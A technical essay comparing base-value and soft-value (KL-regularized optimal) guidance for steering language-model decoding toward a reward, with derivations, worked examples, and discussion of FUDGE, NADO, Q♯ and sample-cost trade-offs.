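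For rewards of 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.0625 at λ = 0.5, 0.125 at λ = 1 and 0.375 at λ = 3. The variance term alone can reach these limits but not exceed them, because the variance of a reward between a and b is at most (b − a)²/4.

### When the gap cancels

A gap that is the same for every candidate token has no effect on sampling. For two candidates z and z′, the log-odds under the two kinds of guidance differ by λ times the difference between their gaps, or approximately

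(λ²/2) [σ²(sz) − σ²(sz′)].

Guidance changes the log-odds between two tokens by λ times the difference in their values. Halving λ therefore halves this change but divides its error by about four. With rewards of 0 and 1, the upper limit on the gap means base-value guidance gets the odds between two tokens wrong by a factor of at most 1.03 at λ = 0.5, 1.13 at λ = 1 and 3.1 at λ = 3.

The two scores give the same next-token distribution at every λ if the candidates' reward distributions are identical except for a shift. Shifting a distribution changes its mean but not its gap, so all the gaps are equal and cancel. This covers several situations:

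- **The last token.** Each candidate leads to a single known reward, and two single values always differ by a shift.
- **A reward that later text cannot change.** Once the next token completes the final answer to a mathematics problem, for example, closing remarks may not affect the grade.
- **Gaussian rewards with equal variances.** The gap is then exactly λσ²/2 for every candidate.

Zhou and colleagues' criticism is that squared-error regression implicitly assumes the Gaussian case. If that assumption were true, the soft value would produce the same policy as the base value, and there would be no reason to prefer the soft value.

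Conversely, if rewards are bounded and the two scores agree at every λ, the reward distributions must be shifts of each other, because the average exponential of the reward at every λ determines a bounded distribution. Equal variances are not enough to make the scores agree at every λ. The earlier prefixes with 12 and 4 successes out of 16 both have a variance of 0.1875, but they are skewed in opposite directions. At λ = 0.5, both kinds of guidance multiply the odds in favour of the better prefix by 1.28, but at λ = 2 the two factors clearly differ, as shown earlier.

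### What the disagreement costs

Dymetman's proof that π* is optimal also puts a price on the wrong odds, since any policy π falls short of π* on the whole-response objective by

(1/λ) KL(π ‖ π*).

Liu states the version for multi-step processes, crediting papers from 2017 and 2020, in which the divergence is a sum over steps:

shortfall = (1/λ) E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t)) ].

We can therefore price base-value guidance one token at a time. Write G(sz) for the gap after token z. Base-value guidance samples in proportion to π*(z|s) exp(−λ G(sz)). When the exponent is small, the KL divergence between these two distributions is about half the variance of the exponent. Liu uses the same approximation for errors in estimated values, but here the values are exact and the error comes from the choice of score. Since G(sz) is about λσ²(sz)/2, the divergence is about λ⁴/8 times the variance of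 σ²(sz), and dividing by λ gives

cost of one token ≈ (λ³/8) Var_z[σ²(sz)].

The outer variance is taken over the base model's possible next tokens. If the reward variance is the same after every token, the loss at this order is zero, however large that variance is. For tokens A and B, the reward variances are 0 and 0.25, so the variance across the two tokens is 1/64. The formula gives a loss of 0.0020 at λ = 1 and 0.0156 at λ = 2, compared with exact losses of 0.0018 and 0.0117. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to G also gives an upper bound of λ³(b − a)⁴/512 per token, which holds at any guidance strength.

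Small losses per token may add up over a long response, but a response can contain only so many tokens with such losses, because each token that changes the expected reward reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. By the law of total variance, the reward variance falls on average by Var_z[V(sz)] when the base model writes a token z from s. A response therefore cannot contain 500 tokens at the per-token limit, which would lose almost a full point in total with rewards of 0 and 1 at λ = 1.

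This lets us derive a limit that does not depend on length. To leading order, the per-token costs add up to

(λ³/8) Var_y[ Σ_t Var_z[V(s_t z)] ],

where y is a response from the base model. The inner sum is the one that determines the discount on high-stakes choices. From any prefix s, its expected remaining total is σ²(s), which is never more than (b − a)²/4. Liu proves an inequality for sums with this property, and it limits the total cost to λ³(b − a)² σ²(s₀)/16.

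The optimal policy's advantage over the unguided base model is the gap at the prompt, about λσ²(s₀)/2. As a fraction of this advantage, the loss from base-value guidance is at most about λ²(b − a)²/8. For rewards of 0 and 1, that is 3% at λ = 0.5 and 12.5% at λ = 1. The advantage is at most 0.06 and 0.125 at these strengths, so neither score can improve much on the base model.

### An example at three strengths

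The small tree that Zhou and colleagues use against base-value guidance shows where the approximation stops working. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the base model chooses each branch half the time. The right branch has a base value of 0.05, a variance of 0.0475 and a third central moment of 0.0428, which gives these figures:

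| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right branch: base value | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Base value plus variance term | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Third-moment term added | 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.185 |
| Exact soft value | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.223 |
| Probability of right: base-value guidance | 49.4% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| With the variance term in the score | 49.5% | 49.3% | 51.6% |
| Optimal policy | 49.5% | 49.6% | 59.1% |
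| Available gain lost by base-value guidance | 0.2% | 0.8% | 12% |
| Gain lost with the variance term | under 0.01% | 0.06% | 4% |

At λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, base-value guidance loses less than 1% of the gain, even though it steers slightly further from the right branch than it should. The variance term removes most of that loss. At λ = 3, base-value guidance makes the right branch less likely, whereas the optimal policy makes it more likely. The variance term corrects the direction but accounts for only 41% of the gap, because the rare reward of 1 makes the distribution highly skewed.

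The skew also affects where the ranking changes. Based on means and variances alone, the right branch would overtake the left at λ = 2.1, but its exact soft value reaches 0.1 at λ = 1.37.

The variance term can also be too large. If the right branch succeeded 95% of the time, its base value would be 0.95 and its soft value at λ = 3 would be 0.984. Adding the variance term gives 1.021, which exceeds the highest possible reward and is further from the soft value than the uncorrected 0.95. At λ = 1 the correction still helps, giving 0.974 when the exact soft value is 0.968.

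### A test with sampled continuations

Anyone who can sample from the base model and run the reward function can check whether the choice of score matters for a particular task:

1. Generate a few responses and pick prefixes where the base model is unsure of the next token.
2. Append each of the most likely next tokens in turn, let the base model finish the response a few hundred times, and grade the results.
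3. Calculate the mean and variance of the rewards for each candidate, then compare λ/2 times the differences in variance with the differences in mean.

If the variance differences are much smaller after this scaling, the base value is good enough at those prefixes. This comparison is useful for graded rewards, such as those from a reward model, but unnecessary for rewards of 0 and 1, because the success rate alone then determines the soft value.

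Suppose one candidate token has a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Their variances are 0.25 and 1.21. The first token's mean is higher by 0.2, but the second gains λ/2 times the difference in variance under the soft value. At λ = 0.1 this gain is 0.05, so the first token is better under both scores and the odds are nearly the same. At λ = 1 the gain is 0.48, so the second token has the higher soft value. The two soft values are equal near λ = 0.42.

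If rewards are roughly normal, 256 continuations per candidate would give standard errors at λ = 1 of about 0.08 for the difference in mean and 0.05 for the scaled difference in variance. Han and colleagues used ten completions per prefix to check base values, which would be too few here because the standard error of an estimated variance would be nearly half the variance.

The same samples can show whether λ is too large for the variance approximation. Averaging exp(λr) over a candidate's continuations, taking the logarithm and dividing by λ estimates the soft value directly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* shows that this estimate is too low on average. Even so, if it is far from the mean plus the variance term, the skew of the rewards matters and the variance comparison is unreliable.

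To estimate the total loss, the prefixes should come from random positions in the base model's responses, and the per-token formula needs the variance of σ² across candidates, weighted by their base probabilities. Sampling noise inflates this variance. If every candidate had a true reward variance of 1, estimates based on 256 normally distributed rewards each would still have a variance of about 0.008, although the true loss at this order would be zero. To remove the noise on average, one can split each candidate's continuations into two halves, estimate the reward variance separately in each half, and use the covariance between the two sets of estimates.

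## What strong guidance does with each target

When λ is small, base-value guidance loses at most a few percent of the available gain. The loss grows with λ, and under strong guidance the two scores can lead a model to entirely different responses. Zhou and colleagues argue against base-value guidance using a small tree that is simple enough to work through at any guidance strength.

### More guidance, less reward

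As before, the base model takes each branch half the time. The left branch always earns 0.1, while the right branch earns 1 or 0 depending on a later token, and the base model has a 5% chance of earning 1 there.

Base-value guidance compares 0.1 with 0.05, so it goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.05λ)). This is less than half at every positive λ and shrinks as λ grows. The optimal policy weighs e^(0.1λ) for the left branch against 0.05e^λ + 0.95 for the right. Once a response has gone right, the two policies behave identically, because only the final choice remains. Both reach the good ending with probability

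0.05e^λ / (0.05e^λ + 0.95).

Zhou and colleagues give only the limits for very large λ, but we can derive the rest from these expressions:

| λ | Base-value guidance: goes right | Average reward | KL (nats) | Optimal policy: goes right | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 0.112 | 0.02 | 49.6% | 0.112 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 43.8% | 0.444 | 1.02 | 83.5% | 0.757 | 2.17 |
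| 10 | 37.8% | 0.439 | 1.16 | 99.8% | 0.997 | 3.65 |
| 20 | 26.9% | 0.342 | 0.92 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 3.69 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.106 | 0.67 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 3.69 |

Under base-value guidance, the average reward peaks at 0.466 near λ = 6.6 and then falls. At λ = 100 it is lower than at λ = 1. Increasing λ makes the good ending more likely for responses that go to the right, but it also sends fewer responses that way. By λ = 7, 98% of the responses that go to the right already get the good ending, so increasing λ further improves almost none of them and mostly moves responses to the left.

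More guidance never lowers the optimal policy's average reward, because the derivative of that average with respect to λ is the variance of the reward under the policy, which is never negative.

The two soft values cross near λ = 1.37, where 0.05e^λ + 0.95 = e^(0.1λ). Above that point, the two scores shift probability in opposite directions. Measured by reward minus KL/λ, base-value guidance loses 33% of the available gain at λ = 5, 55% at λ = 10 and 97% at λ = 100, up from the earlier 12% at λ = 3.

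Theorem 4.1 of Zhou and colleagues covers the limit as λ grows without bound, where base-value guidance always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy always goes right and earns 1. This holds for any first split that gives both branches some probability, because the split multiplies the odds by a constant while λ changes them exponentially. The improvement guarantee still holds, since the unguided model earns only 0.075 with an even split. But the guarantee is only relative to the unguided model, so it does not rule out strong guidance doing worse than moderate guidance.

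### The divergence depends on the first split

According to Theorem 4.2, the KL divergence from the base model tends to log(1/p_L) under base-value guidance and to log(1/p_R) under the optimal policy, where p_L and p_R are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. Zhou and colleagues conclude that base-value guidance drifts further from the base model if p_L is much smaller than p_R.

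These limits cover only the first choice. The optimal policy also raises the good ending from 5% to nearly 100%, which adds log 20, or 3.00 nats, so its divergence over the whole response tends to log(1/(0.05 p_R)). With an even split, that is 3.69 nats, compared with 0.69 for base-value guidance, so the base-value policy stays closer to the base model here.

The theorem's conclusion still holds when the base model goes left rarely enough. Base-value guidance ends up with the larger divergence when p_L is below 0.05 p_R, or equivalently below 1/21 (about 4.8%). If the base model goes left only 1% of the time, strong base-value guidance ends up 4.61 nats from the base model with a reward of 0.1, while the optimal policy ends up 3.01 nats away with a reward of 1. In that case, λ must exceed 90 before base-value guidance makes left more likely than right.

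Zhou and colleagues use the two theorems to argue that the soft value gives a better trade-off between reward and divergence in general. With exact values there is a shorter argument that works for every tree and every split. The optimal policy maximises reward minus KL/λ, so no policy with the same divergence or less can earn more. The fair comparison is then at equal divergence, where the two policies will usually have different values of λ. In the evenly split tree it comes out like this:

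| Base-value guidance | KL (nats) | Average reward | Optimal policy with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 1.02 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| λ = 6.6 | 1.19 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| λ = 100 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

When both policies use the same λ, most of the difference in reward comes from the optimal policy moving further from the base model. But the part that comes from base-value guidance getting less reward for the same divergence grows from about 0.05 at λ = 5 to 0.28 at λ = 100.

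### A preference for safe, middling prefixes

The tree is an extreme case of a general bias. Strong base-value guidance favors prefixes from which the base model reliably gets a middling reward over prefixes from which it rarely gets an excellent one, even when guidance could steer it to the excellent ending.

For large λ, the soft value of a prefix is approximately

V_λ(s) ≈ best reachable reward − (1/λ) log(1/probability of reaching it),

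where the probability is the base model's. The best reward dominates, and the penalty for its rarity is only logarithmic and shrinks as λ grows. The base value instead multiplies each reward by its probability, so an ending that the base model reaches 5% of the time contributes 5% of its reward, however easily guidance could produce it.

Suppose one token leads to a certain reward of 0.1, and another leads to a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Base-value guidance favours the second token only if p is above 10%, whatever the strength. The optimal policy favours it if

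p > (e^(0.1λ) − 1) / (e^λ − 1),

which is 6.1% at λ = 1, 0.44% at λ = 5 and 0.008% at λ = 10.

Base-value guidance ignores later steering, so it also penalises tokens too heavily for risking disasters that later tokens could avoid. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0.87 for certain, and another leads to 0.9 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Their expected rewards are 0.87 and 0.855. At λ = 10, base-value guidance favours the first token by 1.16 to 1, while the optimal policy favours the second by 1.28 to 1.

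At λ = 10, the optimal policy favors a token with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a perfect reward under the base model over a token with a certain reward of 0.1. Some designers will consider this reckless. It is justified when the scores are exact, because the policy then reaches the perfect ending 69% of the time after choosing the risky token. If the scores are poor, the policy might choose that token and fail to find the ending, and the certain 0.1 would have been better.

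In the limit of strong guidance, base-value guidance picks at each prefix the token whose base-model completions have the highest average reward, splitting ties in the base model's proportions, while the optimal policy becomes the base model restricted to the responses with the highest reachable reward. Base-value guidance can end with any reward from the base model's average up to that maximum, depending on where the tokens with the highest averages lead.

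### When answers are only right or wrong

With rewards of 0 and 1, the tree's trap disappears, because no finished response can earn a safe 0.1. Let p be the base model's chance of success after a candidate token. The optimal policy multiplies the token's base probability by

1 + p(e^λ − 1),

and base-value guidance multiplies it by e^(λp). As noted earlier, both rules rank the candidates identically.

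With exact values, guidance with either score also succeeds with a probability that tends to 1 as λ grows. For base-value guidance, the sampler becomes greedy in this limit. The base model's chance of success before a token is an average of its chances after each possible token, so choosing the best token never lowers it. If the chance starts above zero, it therefore stays above zero to the end. A finished response has a chance of either 0 or 1, so the greedy sampler's response must succeed.

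The policies differ in how far they move from the base model to get there. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as λ grows, the optimal policy tends to the base model conditioned on success, which he calls the filtered model. This model gives wrong responses zero probability and keeps the base model's proportions among the right ones. If the base model succeeds from the prompt with probability p₀, conditioning divides each right response's probability by p₀, so the divergence from the base model is log(1/p₀). For a problem the base model solves 30% of the time, the filtered model always succeeds, at a divergence of only 1.2 nats.

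Dymetman also proves that the filtered model is closer to the base model than any other policy that always succeeds. We can write the excess exactly. For any policy q that always succeeds,

KL(q ‖ π_ref) = log(1/p₀) + KL(q ‖ filtered model).

He illustrates the setting with five possible responses that have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and its divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats. A policy that always writes the first response earns the same reward at a divergence of 2.30 nats. Every policy that always succeeds has the same expected reward, but the KL penalty favors the filtered model here because its divergence is lower.

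Strong base-value guidance can concentrate on one option much more than the optimal policy does. Suppose the base model is equally likely to try two methods on a mathematics problem, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, depending on later tokens. The optimal policy never favours the better method by more than the ratio of these chances, 1.2 to 1, so under strong guidance it still uses the weaker method 45% of the time. Base-value guidance favours the better method by e^(0.1λ), which is 2.7 to 1 at λ = 10 and about 22,000 to 1 at λ = 100. As λ grows, both policies approach solving the problem every time, but the divergence from the base model approaches 1.20 nats for base-value guidance and 0.60 for the optimal policy.

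That excess comes from one choice, but in a long solution, tiny differences in p at hundreds of tokens can each push a greedy sampler away from the base model without making success more certain. If the sampler ends up with a single response whose base probability is e⁻⁵⁰, the divergence is 50 nats, even if the base model solves the problem 30% of the time. This is a likely reason Zhou and colleagues found that divergence grew much faster under base-value guidance on mathematics problems.

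The loss of variety resembles a problem in training. Dymetman describes models trained on right-or-wrong rewards that become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model. He explains that if the trained model cannot represent the filtered model exactly, a large λ makes a small increase in success outweigh a large loss of variety.

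In his five-response example, one policy succeeds 93% of the time and nearly keeps the filtered model's proportions, while another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. By our calculation, the objective prefers the concentrated policy once λ exceeds about 16. The same preference for concentration applies to any sampler that can only approximate π*. Base-value guidance concentrates on few responses even when every score is exact.

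### Too sharp for easy problems, too weak for hard ones

Ranking the tokens correctly is not enough for sampling, because the odds between them also matter. To compare the two rules, take the logarithm of each factor and see how quickly it rises with p. For base-value guidance the slope is λ everywhere. For the optimal policy it is

1 / (p + 1/(e^λ − 1)),

which is steep when success is unlikely and shallow when it is likely. We can therefore derive a threshold. Base-value guidance separates tokens too sharply when

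p > 1/λ − 1/(e^λ − 1),

and too weakly when p is below that. The threshold is 0.42 at λ = 1, 0.34 at λ = 2, 0.19 at λ = 5 and almost exactly 0.10 at λ = 10. For larger λ it is close to 1/λ.

At λ = 10, the two rules multiply the odds in favour of the better token by these factors:

| Chance of success after each token | Optimal policy | Base-value guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0% | 221 | 1.11 |
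| 2% and 1% | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| 15% and 5% | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| 60% and 50% | 1.20 | 2.72 |
| 95% and 90% | 1.06 | 1.65 |

The optimal policy responds roughly to the ratio of two tokens' chances of success, and base-value guidance to the difference. When both tokens are likely to succeed, the ratio is close to 1 and there is little reason to interfere, since later guidance can still reach a success from either one. When success is unlikely, the difference is small, but the choice of token may determine whether the problem can be solved.

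The top row of the table shows the worst error. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a token that makes success impossible or one that leaves a 1% chance. At λ = 10, base-value guidance writes the first token 47.5% of the time. After the second token, it raises the chance of success from 1% to 99.6%, but its overall success rate is only 52%. The optimal policy at the same λ succeeds 99% of the time.

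Base-value guidance can reach 99%, as the argument about greedy samplers implies, but it needs a λ of about 460. The required λ grows in proportion to 1/p for base-value guidance, but only with log(1/p) for the optimal policy. A λ of 460 would also make base-value guidance practically greedy on every easy problem, so no single λ suits both easy and hard problems.

The optimal policy's strength has a more useful interpretation. Dymetman proposes replacing the penalty weight with the success rate that it produces. If the base model succeeds with probability p₀ and the target rate is μ, the formula for right-or-wrong rewards gives

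λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

With soft-value guidance, raising a 5% success rate to 99% takes a λ of 7.5, and raising a 0.5% rate to 99% takes 9.9. The λ needed with base-value guidance can't be calculated from the starting success rate alone, because the final rate also depends on how the chances of success change from token to token.

### Rewards that are already logarithms

Some rewards are logarithms. Mudgal and colleagues used the log-probability from a classifier of helpful and harmless replies as their dialogue reward, and log(T/1024) as their length reward for a response of T tokens.

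Write q(y) for the classifier's probability on a finished response, so that r(y) = log q(y). Then exp(λ r(y)) is simply q(y)^λ. At λ = 1 the two rules reduce to familiar averages:

- **Soft-value guidance** multiplies each token's probability by E[q(y)], the arithmetic mean of the classifier's probabilities over the base model's continuations.
- **Base-value guidance** multiplies it by exp(E[log q(y)]), their geometric mean.

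At guidance strength λ, the exponential of the soft value is the power mean (E[q^λ])^(1/λ). This is close to the geometric mean when λ is near zero, equals the arithmetic mean at λ = 1 and approaches the largest value of q as λ grows. The exponential of the base value is the geometric mean at every λ.

With the length reward, suppose one token always leads to a 100-token response, and another leads to 10 or 1,000 tokens with equal probability. Both tokens give a geometric mean length of 100, so base-value guidance favours neither at any strength. The arithmetic means are 100 and 505, so at λ = 1 the optimal policy favours the second token by about 5 to 1. Since the length reward ranges from −6.9 to 0 for responses of up to 1,024 tokens, a λ of 1 is already fairly strong.

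A geometric mean is also very sensitive to values near zero. Suppose that after one token, the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to 90% of continuations and 0.000001 to the other 10%. After another token, it gives 0.5 to every continuation. The arithmetic means are 0.89 and 0.5, and the geometric means are 0.25 and 0.5. At λ = 1, the optimal policy favors the first token by 1.8 to 1, while base-value guidance favors the second by 2 to 1. If the classifier gives any continuation a probability of zero, the base value is minus infinity, and base-value guidance rules out the token however good its other continuations are.

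With a safety classifier, a designer might welcome that caution. But the optimal policy doesn't need to avoid the whole prefix, because it multiplies the bad continuation's probability by one millionth when it reaches the point of choosing it.

### FUDGE and NADO already use the optimal target

Suppose q(y) is the probability that a response has some attribute, such as formality. The optimal policy at λ = 1 is then proportional to π_ref(y) × P(attribute | y), which by Bayes' rule is the base model conditioned on the attribute. The soft-value factor for a token, which is the arithmetic mean, is the probability that the base model's finished response will have the attribute.

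*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) derives this token rule from Bayes' rule, without mentioning rewards or KL penalties. It trains a classifier on unfinished text to predict whether the finished text will have a desired attribute, and multiplies each token's probability by the prediction. Zhao and colleagues show that the best possible classifier under this training gives the expected probability of the attribute over the base model's continuations, provided the base model wrote the continuations in the training data. This expectation is the optimal target when the reward is the attribute's log-probability and λ = 1.

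When the reward is 1 if the text has an attribute and 0 otherwise, soft-value guidance approaches the filtered model as λ grows. Its factor, 1 + p(e^λ − 1), becomes proportional to p, which is the multiplier FUDGE uses, so FUDGE also gives the filtered model.

For the reward log P(attribute | y) at λ = 1, FUDGE gives exactly the solution that Zhou and colleagues recommend. They write that "FUDGE does not solve KL-regularized RL", which is true in the sense that FUDGE has no setting for an arbitrary reward and strength.

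Despite its name, CD-FUDGE has a different target from FUDGE. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two by their training loss, which is cross-entropy for FUDGE and squared error for CD-FUDGE, but the sampling rule matters more here. With rewards of 0 and 1, both losses lead to the same p, but FUDGE multiplies a token's base probability by p and CD-FUDGE multiplies it by e^(λp). For two tokens with p of 50% and 25%, FUDGE doubles the odds in favour of the better one, while CD-FUDGE multiplies them by 1.28 at λ = 1 and by 12 at λ = 10. With log-probability rewards, CD-FUDGE learns the mean of the logarithm and so uses the geometric mean.

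Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's outputs by a constant could strengthen their method, but they rightly decline to do this because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. Scaling the log-probability by λ changes the factor to p^λ. For a yes-or-no attribute, however, q is 0 or 1, so q^λ equals q and the optimal factor is still p at any positive λ. Raising p to a higher power only makes the sampler greedier and causes the same needless drift as strong base-value guidance.

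Yang and Klein tested their method on poetry. Given the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet, the base model, GPT-2 Medium, had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. They trained three classifiers, one for each requirement, on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, then added the classifiers' log-probabilities. The sum is correct if the requirements are independent given the prefix, which they assumed was roughly true.

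The guided model met all three requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 Medium alone. In one example that had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" before "clear" so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. It would never have failed with exact probabilities for all three requirements together, so the failures in the other 56% of cases came from classifier errors and the shortcuts in sampling.

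NADO, which Meng and colleagues used to make a model include required keywords, has the same target, and its ideal output is the base model conditioned on passing the test. Meng and colleagues state the problem as minimising KL(π_ref ‖ q) over policies q that never fail. If the base model ever fails, that divergence is infinite for every such policy. Their formula is still the correct solution for the usual direction, KL(q ‖ π_ref), as Dymetman's proof shows.

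They criticize FUDGE because it can train its classifier on labelled text from elsewhere, in which case the classifier's predictions do not describe the base model's own continuations. NADO always trains on the base model's samples. In a test of formal translation, it improved on FUDGE by about 3 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and produced more formal text. Both methods aim at the same target, so this result reflects how well each one learns it.

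Meng and colleagues also derive a version for soft constraints, where a chosen fraction of responses should pass, for example 80% about sport. They leave it untested, but its token factor turns out to be the optimal one for right-or-wrong rewards. If p₀ is the chance of passing from the prompt and μ is the chosen fraction, the factor is proportional to

(μ/p₀) p + ((1 − μ)/(1 − p₀)) (1 − p).

Dividing by the coefficient of (1 − p) gives 1 + p(e^λ − 1), with the same λ that Dymetman's target success rate requires. A fixed target success rate therefore requires a different guidance strength λ for each prompt. For 80% of the responses to be about sport, λ must be 2.8 if the base model writes about sport 20% of the time for that prompt, but only 1.0 if it does so 60% of the time.

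## What each target costs to learn

The comparison so far has mostly assumed exact values, but real scorers learn from sampled continuations. An average of rewards is easier to estimate from samples than an average of exponentiated rewards, so a designer might accept the base value's bias to get a less noisy estimate. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the guidance strength, the spread of the rewards and the kind of text the scorer was trained on.

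### How many continuations each average needs

Suppose the base model completes a prefix N times and earns rewards r₁ to r_N with standard deviation σ. Their mean is an unbiased estimate of the base value for any N, with a standard error of σ/√N. The matching estimate of the soft value is

(1/λ) log[ (1/N) Σ exp(λ rᵢ) ].

Zhao and colleagues explain that the average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. The estimate also can't exceed the best reward in the sample. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) notes that the estimate approaches that reward as λ grows.

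If the rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², the average of exp(λr) over N sampled continuations has a squared relative error of (exp(λ²σ²) − 1)/N. A 10% error in that average changes a token's odds by 10%, and reaching that accuracy takes 100(exp(λ²σ²) − 1) continuations. Estimating the base value to the equivalent accuracy, an error of 0.1/λ in the score, takes 100λ²σ² continuations.

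| λσ | Continuations for the base value | Continuations for the soft value | Continuations that supply half of the exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 172 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 400 | 5,360 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 900 | 810,000 | 1 in 740 |

The last column explains the growth. Half of the exponential average comes from continuations with rewards more than λσ standard deviations above the mean. At λσ = 3, a sample of 100 continuations has an 87% chance of containing none of these, and without them the estimate is usually too low.

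### Where the noise outweighs the bias

These counts measure each estimate against its own target. If the goal is the soft value and rewards are normally distributed, the base value is also too low by λσ²/2, and more samples do not reduce this gap. Relative to a token with a fixed reward, the gap makes the token's odds too low by 39% at λσ = 1, 86% at λσ = 2 and 99% at λσ = 3. The sampled exponential average has a smaller typical error than even the exact base value once N exceeds about 11 at λσ = 1, 72 at λσ = 2 and 8,300 at λσ = 3.

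This comparison favours the base value, because an underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100%. On the scale of the score itself, the soft-value estimate is never more biased than the base-value estimate. By Jensen's inequality it is at least the mean of the same sampled rewards, and on average it is no higher than the true soft value. With one continuation, the two estimates are equal. At λσ = 3, the true soft value is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With eight continuations, the best reward averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the soft-value estimate averages at least 0.73. Too few samples therefore push the estimate towards the base value, but in this case it is still, on average, at least about halfway from the base value to the true soft value.

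The base value does better when the candidates' rewards have similar variances, because the gaps between soft value and base value then cancel. At λσ = 1 with equal variances, base-value guidance has no bias in the log-odds, and the soft-value estimate has 72% more variance. If one variance is 10% above the average and the other 10% below it, the base value's bias in the log-odds is 0.1, and the soft value is more accurate above about 150 continuations per candidate.

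### Right-or-wrong rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, both scores depend only on the chance of success p, so a scorer has to learn p for either one. But by the slopes given earlier, base-value guidance multiplies an error in p by λ, while strong soft-value guidance multiplies it by about 1/p.

To estimate a token's log-odds contribution to within about 0.1 at λ = 10, we would need this many continuations:

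| Chance of success | Base value | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,800 |

The soft value therefore takes fewer samples to estimate than the base value when success is likely. It takes many when success is rare, because estimating it requires distinguishing a small chance of success from none. At p = 1%, a sample of 100 continuations has a 37% chance of containing no success. The estimated soft value is then 0, while the true value at λ = 10 is 0.54. The base value needs few samples here only because base-value guidance treats a 1% chance almost like no chance.

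Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, show that this cost has a ceiling when success is never too rare. They estimate the soft value of each prompt from base-model responses and then train the model against it. In their performance bound, the term for errors in these estimates contains the factor

min{e^λ − 1, 1/p},

where p is the lowest success rate that the base model has on any prompt. If the base model solves every problem at least 5% of the time, the factor never exceeds 20, however large λ is.

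They used eight responses per prompt. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of responses and levelled off at about eight. The training step used λ = 1,000, but they computed the soft values at λ = 2 to get a smoother estimate. At λ = 1,000, one correct response out of eight already gives an estimate of 0.998, so the estimate shows little more than whether any response was correct. Accuracy improved as they raised the λ for the value estimates from 0 to 8, but they warn that a higher λ may set a target the model can't reach. These are values for whole prompts, so the results don't show that eight continuations would be enough to choose between tokens.

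### Learning a distribution instead of an average

A network is typically trained on one reward per prefix, rather than on thousands of sampled continuations for every candidate token, so it has to generalize from similar prefixes. Even the base value is hard to learn this way. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, trained a model on program-reasoning tasks and found that a learned value function worked slightly worse as a baseline than the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. However, unlike a scorer for a frozen base model, their value function had to track a model that changed during training.

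To estimate the soft value, Q♯ trains a network to predict the distribution of rewards and applies the exponential afterwards. This avoids regressing directly on exp(λr). At λ = 10, the regression targets would be 1 for wrong answers and about 22,000 for right ones, and the rare large targets would dominate a squared-error loss.

Exponentiating afterwards still magnifies errors in the predicted probability of high rewards. Suppose every continuation of a prefix earns 0, but the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to a reward of 1. The base value is then 0.001 instead of 0, which raises the token's odds by 1% at λ = 10. The soft value is 0.31 instead of 0, which multiplies the odds by 23.

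Zhou and colleagues prove that Q♯ nevertheless converges. Their Theorem 4.4 covers a version in which the model writes one random token before the base model takes over. Over K rounds, with high probability, the total amount by which the guided policies fall short of the best reward minus KL/λ is at most a constant times

A r_max [ √(L Σ_t Σ_k CV²_{t,k}) + L max_t E_t ].

The sums run over token positions t and rounds k. A is the number of possible next tokens, and r_max is the largest reward. L combines the required confidence with a measure of how much worse the network predicts rewards than the true distribution would. The theorem assumes the network can represent the true distribution.

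CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(λr) (its standard deviation divided by its mean), averaged over the prefixes that guidance reaches. For normally distributed rewards, its square would be exp(λ²σ²) − 1, the quantity used in the sample counts above. The coefficient is zero at any prefix where the reward is already determined. If it is zero at every prefix, the total shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds rather than its square root.

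The envelope E is the largest value of exp(λ(r_max − V_λ(sz))) among the prefixes that the base model can reach. Even one prefix with a soft value far below the maximum reward makes E large. If the maximum reward is 1 and λ = 10, a prefix that is certain to earn 0 gives an envelope of about 22,000.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Corollary 4.5 replaces CV with at most √((1 − p)/p) and the envelope with 1/p, so neither term grows exponentially with λ. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bound doesn't depend on λ if the base model has a sufficient chance of solving the problem. But the base model needs that chance at every prefix it can reach. After a fatal error, p is 0 and 1/p is infinite. The exact envelope, e^λ/(1 + p(e^λ − 1)), stays finite but reaches e^λ at such a prefix.

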